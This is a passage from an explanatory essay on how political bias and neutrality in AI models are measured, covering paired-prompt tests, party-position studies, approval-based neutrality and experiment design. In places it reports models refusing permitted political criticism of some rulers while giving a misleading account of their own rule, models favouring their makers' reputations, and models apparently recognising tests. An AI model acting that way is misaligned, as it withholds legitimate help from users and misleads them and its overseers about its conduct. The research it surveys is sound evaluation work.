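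Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts in which the graders' even-handedness results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5, as a grader, had sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but failed to do what the user had asked. If one party gets an essay and the other gets a polite paragraph about the importance of healthcare, the model has not helped them equally. The graders differed over what counts as help, and a clearer instruction could settle that.

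Consistent grades can also be inaccurate. Because language models learn from much of the same text, two of them may both treat a term as neutral when half the country considers it loaded. Human graders from both parties would disagree more often about such a term, and their disagreement would be useful information.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI built its test differently. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's post, the company describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, which range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, looking for five faults:

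- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the user's slant.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** stressing one legitimate perspective when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer.
- **Political refusals:** declining a political question without a valid reason.

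Anthropic's comparison could easily miss two of these faults, which concern how the model treats the person asking. If a model's answers were contemptuous of both liberals and conservatives, they would match, but every user would have grounds for complaint.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. The scores are hard to interpret on their own, because even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, but they are more useful for comparing conditions. The models were nearly objective when the wording was neutral or slightly slanted, and showed moderate bias when it was charged. When bias appeared, it was mostly personal opinion, one-sided coverage or escalation, while refusals were rare.

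In OpenAI's test, strongly charged liberal prompts pulled the models away from objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did. This might reflect a real political asymmetry in the models, or the liberal prompts may have been more provocative. On immigration, the charged liberal question asks why the country pays for "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. The conservative one calls migration an invasion and asks why the military isn't used to make the border safer. These questions differ in their facts, their tone and what they ask for. A paired design, in which liberal and conservative prompts closely mirror each other, avoids much of this problem, but its prompts sound less like what real people would write.

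OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all responses showed any sign of political bias. That total includes non-political responses, such as recipes and computer code. If 5 per cent of responses were political, the same figure would allow bias in up to 0.2 per cent of those, or one in 500. That is still low, but it is twenty times the headline rate and could mean many biased answers because ChatGPT produces so many responses.

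### Eight parties instead of two

American tests are mostly designed for two political sides, but the parties in Sweden's parliamentary election on 13 September 2026 included eight that already held seats. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested how six models wrote about the campaign's issues. They took 97 policy proposals from online questionnaires that match voters with parties and added ten statements of their own. They then combined the resulting 107 issues with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, press releases and social media captions. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models, all in Swedish.

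Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the answers into five categories ranging from exclusively in favour of the proposal to exclusively against it, and a sixth for refusals. The refusal rates in the table are for all the requests, and the other figures are for the neutral requests only.

| Model | Issues with mostly balanced answers | Issues with mostly one-sided answers in favour | Refusals |
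|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0.9% |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0.7% |

No model answered mostly against any proposal. The requests probably explain this more than the models do. One example of a neutral request is to write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a model that complies will argue for the euro. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that wording could explain the pattern. But wording can't explain the differences between models, since every model got the same requests.

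Wording also can't explain what Grok did on gender. Bruinsma and colleagues gave each model a position on each issue by scoring its answers from +2 (exclusively in favour) to −2 (exclusively against) and taking the average. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 answers exclusively in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 exclusively against. Its position was therefore

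(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46,

while the other five models averaged +0.83. On whether to repeal the Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92 and the others +0.79. The conservative answer is "no" to one proposal and "yes" to the other, and Grok was well to the conservative side of the other models on both. It was also more favourable to deporting dual citizens and to banning burqas in public.

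When explicitly asked to argue one side, the models mostly complied, but they did so more often when asked to oppose a proposal (97 to 99 per cent of the time) than when asked to support one (83 to 93 per cent). Because the proposals came from both left and right, this gap doesn't amount to a party bias. It does suggest that the models give slightly less help to people who want to change something than to people who oppose the change, and a test that sorted requests only by party would miss this.

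Bruinsma and colleagues measured the average distance between each model's position and each party's on the 97 issues from the questionnaires. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, at distances from 1.45 to 1.52, although Grok was practically as close to the conservative Moderates. The differences between parties were not statistically significant for any model after correction for the number of comparisons.

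The scoring gives another reason not to call the models Social Democrats. The questionnaires coded each party's answers as −2, −1, +1 or +2, and never as 0. A model that always wrote perfectly balanced answers would have a position of 0, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's answers. If the party chose the strong option half the time, the distance would be 1.5. The models' distances are close to 1.5, and a party could come out nearest simply because it answered more mildly than the others.

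Bastiaan Bruinsma concluded in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that one cannot say the models support any party. A check of Gemini's sorting by two human coders, covering 540 answers, was not complete when the paper appeared. Until it is, small differences between the models deserve less trust than Grok's large ones.

### Criticising kings and presidents

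A political dispute can also be between a government and its critics. In July 2026, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* compared models' willingness to criticise the authorities in ten places. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

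The Board put seven requests to ten models concerning four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. It repeated each request five times and obtained 13,524 answers. Two requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14 per cent of these for targets in the permissive places and 34 per cent for targets in the restrictive ones. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives the example of Claude, which would make a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but not one criticising the king of Thailand.

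The classification is unusually well checked. Two people independently labelled each of 390 answers as a refusal or not, with high agreement (alpha = 0.964), and the automated classifiers matched the final human labels 97 per cent of the time. Refusal is easier to recognise than slant, which makes agreement easier to reach. The Board also counted evasions, such as a limerick with no criticism in it, as refusals.

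Whether the difference is a failure of neutrality depends on whether the side-swap test exchanges only the kings of Thailand and Britain or their laws as well. A model that declined to criticise any ruler whose country jails critics would pass if the laws were swapped too. Such a rule might protect the user, since a protester with a flyer runs a greater risk in Bangkok than in London. But the Board sent its requests from Australia, where Thai law doesn't apply, and the only sign that the user was in Thailand was the mention of a protest there.

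Some refusals fail any version of the test. When the Board asked for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, models refused, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the flyer about Trump. The Board rightly warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. Even so, a user who had asked only about Xi would have wrongly believed that the model applied the same rule to every leader.

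When the models gave a yes-or-no opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments than the restrictive ones. They were also more likely to discourage protest against the restrictive governments, often because of the danger. Because the first tendency favours permissive governments and the second favours restrictive ones, a single score for favouring or opposing a government would have hidden both.

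The models gave more than 3,500 answers to the requests for flyers and limericks, so a 20-point gap among these ten places is unlikely to be due to chance. A claim about restrictive governments in general is weaker, because it rests on only five, which the Board chose as prominent examples. The Board also asked everything in English. ABC News describes a separate study by American university researchers, published in *Nature* in May, in which ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that this depends on the definition.

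### Models on their own makers

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Lennart Finke and Stephen Casper tested whether models go easier on the companies that built them. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the answers, so they could not choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result. They then used 25 kinds of request to ask 21 models from seven companies about 206 news stories, each damaging to one of those companies.

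A model may treat its maker more kindly than other companies because the others have worse scandals. Some models are also gentler about every company. Finke and Casper's statistical model allows for both, and for differences between graders and between kinds of request. Roughly, it compares how much more favourably a company's models treat stories about that company than stories about others with the same difference for outside models. Suppose a company's models give stories about it an average favourability of 0.50 and stories about other companies 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. If outside models give the same two sets of stories 0.42 and 0.40, 0.02 of the difference comes from the stories and the remaining 0.08 is partiality.

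The estimate was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI, each very unlikely to be due to chance. It was close to zero for Alibaba, Meta and Google. Given a blog post about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, Claude Opus 4.7 advised the user to keep the subscription. That advice may be sensible. The evidence of partiality is that Anthropic's models favored Anthropic in this way more than the double comparison would predict, and a reader could not have noticed this from a single answer.

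*Corporate Loyalty* does not establish the cause. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or it might have produced the tendency by accident, for instance by training them on its employees' writing. A model might also have developed the tendency without anyone intending it. Only in the first case would the company lack neutrality of aim, but the conduct is equally partial in all three. At all four companies, the newest models were the least partial. This could be progress, though newer models may also be better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models mentioned that the user might be testing them, for example with a fabricated document.

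The result also depends on the task. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which models read a social media post that tagged an AI company, then estimated the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human ability in all areas). Each model answered 3,000 times with its own maker tagged and 15,000 times with one of five other companies tagged. Tagging OpenAI made no difference to the estimates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and Gemini's estimates shifted against its own maker. OpenAI's models can therefore treat OpenAI's scandals somewhat leniently without favouring the company in a forecast.

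### Developers grading their own models

Anthropic used a Claude model to grade Claude and its rivals, and OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking to grade several models, including itself. Under the standard used to overturn Lord Cottenham's ruling in the canal case, neither developer should grade its own test, whether or not its interest affected the scores.

The evidence that this distorted the results is weak. Anthropic's grader scored Gemini and Grok slightly higher than both Claude models, which does not suggest favouritism. Finke and Casper tested whether their own judge models favoured answers about their makers and found no effect. But those judges did not know which model had written each answer, so the result is weak evidence about a grader that does know. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had earlier reported that language models recognise and favour their own writing, while *A Shared Taste for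 Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text. A general preference for model-written text would matter little here, because models write every answer in a paired-prompt test.

A developer can help its own model in other ways besides choosing the grader. It also selects the topics, defines bias and decides which system prompts to use, and it can delay publication until the numbers look good. GPT-5's missing system prompt probably affected its ranking more than any bias Claude had toward its own writing.

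Recusal would be hard to arrange, since every capable grader is made by a company with an interest in the rankings. Even independent researchers depend on such graders. Finke and Casper used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the most damaging news stories, and Google was among the companies they audited. Their double comparison limits the harm, because every company's models discussed the same Google stories that Gemini had picked.

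The rule of necessity lets an interested judge sit when nobody else can, but it doesn't excuse secrecy. Anthropic did well to publish its prompts and grading instructions, so that a critic can rerun the test with another grader. A rival could also rerun it with system prompts restored. It would be better still for an outside body to write new prompt pairs for each round and keep them private until the models had answered, since a developer can train a model on published pairs.

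### Equally wrong answers

A symmetry test would pass two essays that match in length, tone and confidence, even if both were full of errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This high error rate is compatible with the high even-handedness scores because symmetry tests do not measure accuracy.

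Developers can test accuracy separately. For the 2026 midterms, Anthropic used more than 600 prompts to check whether Claude searched the web when users asked about candidates, polling or voting procedures. Searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but it can find recent changes that are missing from the model's training data, such as a candidate who joined a race last week.

The choice of topics limits what any score can show. Anthropic concentrated on American politics and gave its 150 topics equal weight, so a dispute that dominates an election counted as much as one that few voters had heard of. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. A high average can also hide poor results on one topic. A model that failed all nine pairs on abortion but passed every other pair would still score above 99 per cent.

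The requests in these tests also differ from what people usually ask. In a week in autumn 2026, Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations and found that 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only about 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for. Most people wanted information. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the political share rose to about 10 per cent on Election Day, and that users were much more likely to ask for help deciding in lower-profile contests such as judicial races and ballot measures. Few paired prompts cover contests such as the election of a county judge. A model may also have much more information about one candidate than the other, so even a sincere attempt to treat them alike will produce a full answer and a thin one.

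The tests also include little conversation. Anthropic's test and the Swedish one both used a single request and a single answer, and Bruinsma says studying the effect of a user's history is a next step for the Swedish team. A model that is even-handed in its first reply could drift towards the user's opinion over the next twenty. Testers could look for this with paired conversations, in which two scripted users press the model from opposite sides. But after a few turns the model will have said different things to each user, and the tester must decide what an equivalent next question would be.

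## Measuring whether each side finds it fair

A model can pass every paired-prompt test and still seem biased to half its users. Whether people find something neutral is also separate from whether it changes their opinions. Readers can ignore an article they consider fair or be partly persuaded by one they consider biased.

### One broadcast, two complaints

In the hostile media effect, opposing partisans each see the same coverage as biased against them. The name comes from research at Stanford University, published as *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985). The research began with a telephone survey of 160 registered voters three days before the 1980 American presidential election. Two-thirds thought the media had been fair. Of those who saw favouritism, 89 per cent thought it worked against their own candidate. But these voters had followed different newspapers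 and programmes, so some may have seen coverage that really was biased against their candidate.

To rule this out, everyone had to see the same coverage. Vallone and his colleagues tried this after the election with articles about the candidates and found no general effect, perhaps because few participants still had strong feelings. They found an issue that people did feel strongly about in September 1982, when militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut after Israeli forces had moved into the west of the city. American television discussed at length whether Israel was responsible.

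The researchers recruited 144 students, of whom 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral views. All watched the same six news segments, 36 minutes in total, and then rated the coverage. On the scale in the first row, 1 means strongly biased against Israel, 5 means fair and 9 means strongly biased in its favour.

| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
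| References to Israel seen as favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel seen as unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers expected to turn more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Part of the disagreement was about what a fair report would contain. People who think the truth is nearly all on one side will see an even split as a distortion. The two groups also disagreed about what they had just watched, since their estimates of favourable references differed. When Vallone and colleagues adjusted for those estimates, the groups still differed about bias, so both kinds of disagreement contributed. Within each partisan group, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side.

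The experiment gives no support to editors who sometimes take complaints from both sides as proof that they got the balance right. Suppose a programme slightly favours Israel and deserves a 5.5, and hostility shifts each group's rating by two points. The pro-Israeli viewers will give it 3.5 and the pro-Arab viewers 7.5, so both will complain, although only the pro-Arab viewers have good reason to. Vallone and colleagues had no objective measure of fairness and left that question to content analysis. They also could not rely on the neutral students to judge fairness. That group's ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, but this was because of its less knowledgeable members.

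### Maximum equal approval

Even if neither side will call an answer perfectly fair, one can look for the answer that both accept most readily. In 2025, Stray proposed this as a definition of neutrality for AI models, called it "maximum equal approval", and compared it to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

In the formal version that Stray and colleagues published in May 2026, s₁ and s₂ measure the two sides' approval of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. One answer beats another if it raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. The answers that no other answer beats form the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval, |s₁ − s₂|.

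Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and people on each side rate three possible answers:

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An essay in favour | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| The best case for each side | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| A refusal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but both groups prefer the two-sided answer, so the refusal is not on the frontier. Without the frontier, a model could count as perfectly neutral by giving answers that both groups dislike equally. The essay and the two-sided answer are both on the frontier, because supporters prefer the essay and opponents prefer the two-sided answer. Of these, the two-sided answer wins because it has the smaller gap, 0.03.

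The choice of answer can also depend on how one measures inequality. Suppose one answer scores 0.55 and 0.60 with the two sides, and a second scores 0.70 and 0.56. The first has the smaller gap, but the second would raise one side's approval by 15 points and lower the other's by only 4. A rule that maximised the lower of the two scores would choose the second, because its lower score is 0.56 rather than 0.55. Stray and colleagues used the gap, but found that other rules gave similar results on their data.

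### Which answers both sides approved

The study covered 20 American disputes about values, such as gun control and the death penalty. For each dispute, Stray and colleagues took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. Five models answered every question with minimal instructions. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 also wrote three answers to each question, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced answer had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. There were 1,600 answers in total.

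The raters were 7,434 Americans. Each stated a position on four of the issues and rated one randomly chosen answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the average approval for each kind of answer and the number of issues on which it was the maximum equal approval choice.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
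| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

A score of 0.68 reflects how strongly raters approved, not the share who approved. Raters who neither agreed nor disagreed that they approved of the answer counted as 0.5, and those who agreed counted as 0.75. The balanced answers therefore got fairly mild approval, but from both sides.

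Liberals liked four of the five default models more than conservatives did. Grok was the exception, with a gap of only one point, but other answers usually pleased both sides more than Grok's did, so it reached the frontier on just one issue. On school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, conservatives liked most of the default answers more than liberals did.

The two GPT rows at the top of the table are the most useful to compare because they differ only in instructions. Asking for balance raised conservative approval from 0.60 to 0.68 and lowered liberal approval from 0.72 to 0.69. Since the same model wrote both sets of answers and raters saw them at random, this is good evidence that a simple instruction can make a model acceptable to more people.

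Stray and colleagues found that raters approved less of a balanced answer than of one that took their own side. The average drop was under 10 per cent for both sides, but conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 per cent on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people's dislike of seeing the other side included at all. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers objected, "There are not two sides of this coin". The explanation is plausible, though two paragraphs of similar length can still differ in quality.

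When people were asked whether the answer was fair, the average loss was at most 2 per cent. This is reassuring for developers who worry that balance will drive users away. But it also means people rated an essay arguing only their own side as at least as fair as one that presented both. One reader's rating is therefore poor evidence of fairness, and a survey has to include people from both sides.

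### Slant and coverage

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans whether models' answers favoured one of the two parties. As Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, more than 10,000 people judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven.

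The Democrats' responses are more informative because Democrats said the models' answers favoured their own side. The hostile media effect cannot explain this, since it would have led them to complain that the models leaned right. This does not prove that the answers were unfair, since Democrats may simply have recognised arguments they agreed with.

In the study by Westwood and his colleagues, the models of Elon Musk's company xAI ranked as the second most slanted to the left. The Grok model that Stray and colleagues tested a year later was almost equally popular with both sides. The model had changed by then, but the two studies also asked different questions. People on both sides can agree that an answer leans left and still dislike it equally.

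*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how many viewpoints a model's answer represents. The researchers put 60 questions to 1,208 Americans, who wrote down their own views and voted on one another's statements. The researchers then grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as sharing a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for how well it represents them. The Overton score is the share of viewpoints covered, and is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that people in a society treat as reasonable.

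On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, support for stricter laws (held by 61 per cent) and a mixed position (5 per cent), would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it, and would give the same answer about 0.66.

The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight covered it would raise the score only to 0.69. This is a large shortfall, though the models date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones may do better.

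| Measure | What readers judge | What counts as ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived slant | Which party the answer favours | Readers see no lean towards either party |
| Overton score | How well the answer represents their own view | Every group with a reasonable view feels represented |
| Maximum equal approval | Whether they approve of the answer | Approval is as high as possible while being equal on both sides |

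An answer can do well on one measure and badly on the others. If a model replies that gun control is a complex issue on which people disagree, readers may see no slant, but no group will find its view represented and few people will be pleased. Poole-Dayan and colleagues looked for this conflict in seven models that Westwood's team had also tested. Models with higher Overton scores tended to seem more slanted to readers (r = −0.41). With only seven models, a correlation that strong would appear by chance about a third of the time, so it is weak evidence of a general trade-off. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest Overton score on the shared questions but ranked second for slant.

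The Overton score is also a flawed target, because a model can raise it by adding more views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes pairing coverage with validity, the share of views in the answer that people support. If people hold six views and an answer presents four of them plus one that nobody holds, its coverage is 4/6 and its validity is 4/5. Listing every conceivable position would raise coverage but lower validity.

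Stray and colleagues point out that adding one group's view may reduce another group's approval, and that long answers are harder to read. They suggest fixing the number of positions at k and choosing them so that any sufficiently like-minded group making up at least 1/k of the population is represented. With six positions, a group would need about 17 per cent of the population to be guaranteed a place. The mixed position on gun control, with 5 per cent, would have no such guarantee, although it counts as much as the majority view in the unweighted Overton score.

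### Confidence in a judge who steps aside

Courts use recusal partly to keep public confidence, so it matters whether people trust a judge more for withdrawing. The political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira tested this in West Virginia in early 2009, while the *Caperton* case about Don Blankenship's campaign spending was before the US Supreme Court. They published the study in the *Journal of Politics* as *Campaign support, conflicts of interest, and judicial impartiality* (Gibson and Caldeira, 2012), but the figures here come from the working paper of the same title (Gibson and Caldeira, 2009).

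Interviewers told a representative sample of residents about a fictional judge, Justice Anderson, and a lawsuit involving an insurance company whose head had backed his election. The story had 24 versions, and 41 to 45 people heard each one. Anderson accepted campaign contributions in some versions, while in others he refused them or the company's head paid for advertisements independently. The versions also varied in the size of the support, whether Anderson withdrew, who won, and whether his vote decided the case.

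When Anderson had accepted contributions and stayed on the case, 33.7 per cent of people believed he could be a fair and impartial judge, compared with 48.6 per cent when he had accepted them but withdrew. Recusal therefore helped, but about half the public still doubted him. On an index of impartiality and legitimacy from 0 to 1, he scored 0.51 if he withdrew after accepting the money and 0.69 if he withdrew after refusing it.

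The 0.69 is not quite a score for a judge with no conflict, because nearly half of the people who heard that Anderson had refused the money were still fairly certain that he had a conflict of interest. They may have assumed that nobody offers money to a stranger. Every version of the story mentioned the company's support, so the experiment may understate how much a conflict reduces trust.

A larger problem with using these results to judge recusal is that the survey did not measure whether people thought the remaining judges had decided this case fairly. It measured whether they thought Anderson could be fair, whether they would accept his decisions, and whether they would see the court as legitimate if all its judges had been elected in the same way. Recusal is mainly meant to protect the remaining judges' decision, and people might have trusted that decision completely while still distrusting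 Anderson.

One version closely matched the real *Caperton* dispute, with large independent spending and a judge who stayed on the case and cast the deciding vote. Of the about 43 people who heard it, 56.8 per cent thought the judge could be fair. Caperton's own poll had found that more than 67 per cent doubted Justice Benjamin's fairness. The small group gives the survey figure a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, but the two results are still hard to reconcile. Differences in wording may explain much of the gap, since the survey described a fictional judge and a party to the lawsuit had produced the poll.

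*Judicial Impartiality, Campaign Contributions, and Recusals* (Gibson and Caldeira, 2013) reports a national survey experiment in which the size of the campaign support for a judge made little difference to people's judgments of fairness. Who won the case did not matter either, once Gibson and Caldeira accounted for the other parts of the story. That fits the law's emphasis on a judge's connections and conduct over the result. Recusal restored some perceived fairness, but people still saw less fairness than when the judge had no conflict.

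### Trust as the purpose of neutrality

Stray and colleagues defend approval as a standard by arguing, based on research about mediation, that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. If liberals and conservatives each consult only a model that agrees with them, they may have no shared source of information for settling any other dispute. In the study, people who approved of an answer were also more likely to trust the model and to say they would use it again.

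They also expect the method to discourage deception. Readers should mark down weak arguments for their own side and misleading arguments for the other, so an answer that satisfies both sides should contain strong, honest arguments. This resembles cross-examination and may often work, but only if at least one side notices an error and minds it. If both sides in a debate about prison sentences wrongly believe that burglary is rising, neither will object to an answer that repeats the mistake.

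A false belief held by only one side causes a different problem. Suppose an accurate answer about a vaccine mandate scores 0.75 with supporters and 0.45 with opponents, many of whom reject its safety figures. A vaguer answer without the figures scores 0.62 and 0.60. Neither answer scores higher with both sides, so both are on the frontier, and the rule selects the vaguer one.

Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions about values, but this does not remove the difficulty. Whether to impose a mandate is a question about values, but the answer depends partly on facts, and they say that facts and values are deeply entangled. They leave open, for future research, whether maximum equal approval favours true answers. On perceived slant, Hall similarly accepts that people may see a false answer as neutral and a true one as biased. A developer could reduce the risk by first excluding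 inaccurate answers and then using approval to choose among the rest. Somebody would still have to judge accuracy separately, because approval does not measure it.

The rule also favours whichever side is harder to please. If conservatives distrust AI and mark every answer down by 0.10, an answer that would have scored 0.68 with both sides gets 0.58 from conservatives and 0.68 from liberals. The model can then equalise approval only by leaning towards the conservatives. The nearly equal scores for balanced answers suggest this was not a serious problem in the study overall, but its participants had little reason to exaggerate. If a company announced that ratings would determine how its model discussed abortion, campaigners on both sides would have reason to rate every balanced answer as low as possible.

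Critics of formal equality object that treating unequal sides equally preserves the existing balance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and that less powerful groups are often minorities. But some powerful groups are also small. If landlords make up 5 per cent of a city and tenants 40 per cent, weighting the two sides equally gives each landlord eight times as much influence over the answer as each tenant. Their better reply is that people often disagree about which side has more power. A model that favoured the side it considered weaker would lose the trust of people who saw the situation differently.

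Approval in ordinary use may be a less reliable sign of fairness than approval in a survey. Stray's participants rated answers to questions that other people had written. A real user often reveals an opinion while asking, and *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models then cover a narrower range of views. The user may be very happy with that narrower answer. A company that collected ratings only from the person who asked would reward flattery, and people on the other side would never see the answer.

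Equal approval also doesn't show which way an answer shifts people's opinions. An answer could score 0.70 with both sides and still move most undecided readers in one direction. Stray's research proposal, *Politically Neutral AI* (2025), included a plan to measure people's political opinions before and after they read an answer, separately from their ratings of its fairness. The 2026 study measured approval but not changes in opinion, and it asked everyone to choose a side, so it has no separate results for undecided people.

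Asking partisans to estimate the effect on other people would not measure it reliably. In the Beirut experiment, pro-Israeli students expected 68 per cent of neutral viewers to become more negative towards Israel, and pro-Arab students expected 37 per cent. Both groups had watched the same 36 minutes of television, so at least one was badly wrong.

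## Experiments on the effects on each side

People are poor judges of how a programme or an answer affects others. To measure the effect, researchers have to give the programme or answer to some people chosen at random, withhold it from the rest, and compare the two groups afterwards. The choice has to be random because voters who ask a chatbot where to vote were probably going to vote anyway, so their turnout would be higher than other people's even if the chatbot were useless. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, apart from whether they were given the chatbot.

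### Four groups of voters

A test of outcome neutrality needs this comparison on both sides of a dispute. To test the assistant that reminds people to vote, the researcher gives it to a random half of candidate A's supporters and a random half of B's. Suppose turnout among A's supporters is 55 per cent with the assistant and 50 per cent without it, and the figures for B's supporters are 51 and 48 per cent. The assistant has raised turnout by 5 points on A's side and 3 points on B's, a difference of 2 points in A's favour.

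The baseline is whatever the groups without the assistant get instead. An assistant that is neutral compared with nothing could therefore still favour A compared with a leaflet, if B's supporters are the ones who read leaflets.

Two groups are enough if the help is persuasion and voters have only two options. When a voter moves from A to B, A loses one supporter and B gains one, so the researcher can combine the two sides and check whether total support has moved.

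Chance makes all this expensive. If a yes-or-no outcome is near 50 per cent in a group of n people, the variance of the measured proportion is 0.25/n. The difference between the two sides' effects combines four groups, so its variance is 4 × 0.25/n, or 1/n. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is therefore 1/√n. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of clearing that line, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. For a true difference d, each group needs

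n = (2.8/d)²

people. Detecting a 1-point difference (d = 0.01) takes 280², or about 78,000 people in each of the four groups, and about 314,000 altogether. That is four times the total needed to detect a 1-point effect on one side alone.

Participants in one of the AI experiments described below earned $15 an hour for a task of about 12 minutes, or $3 each. At that rate, paying 314,000 people would cost about $940,000. Anthropic's paired-prompt test needs 2,700 answers, which would cost $135 at five cents each. This difference in cost largely explains why researchers test conduct much more often than effects.

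Researchers need fewer people if they measure opinions beforehand. If the earlier answers have a correlation of r with the later ones, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.9, they would need about 15,000 people per group instead of 78,000. This works best for opinions that people hold steadily, which are also the hardest to change.

### Finding no difference and showing equality

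Finding no significant difference does not show that the effects are equal. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the difference is 10 points, so even a 15-point difference would not be significant. A developer who wanted to report no significant difference could get that result by running a small trial.

To show that the effects are equal, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance, such as 1 point, and then show that the whole range of plausible differences, usually the 90 per cent confidence interval, lies inside it. The table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80 per cent chance of success. The last two rows assume that the effects really are equal.

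| What the researcher wants to show | People per group | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has an effect of 1 point on one side | 39,000 | 2 | 78,000 |
| Its effects on the two sides differ by 1 point | 78,000 | 4 | 314,000 |
| Its effects are equal to within 1 point | 86,000 | 4 | 343,000 |
| Its effects are equal to within 5 points | 3,400 | 4 | 13,700 |

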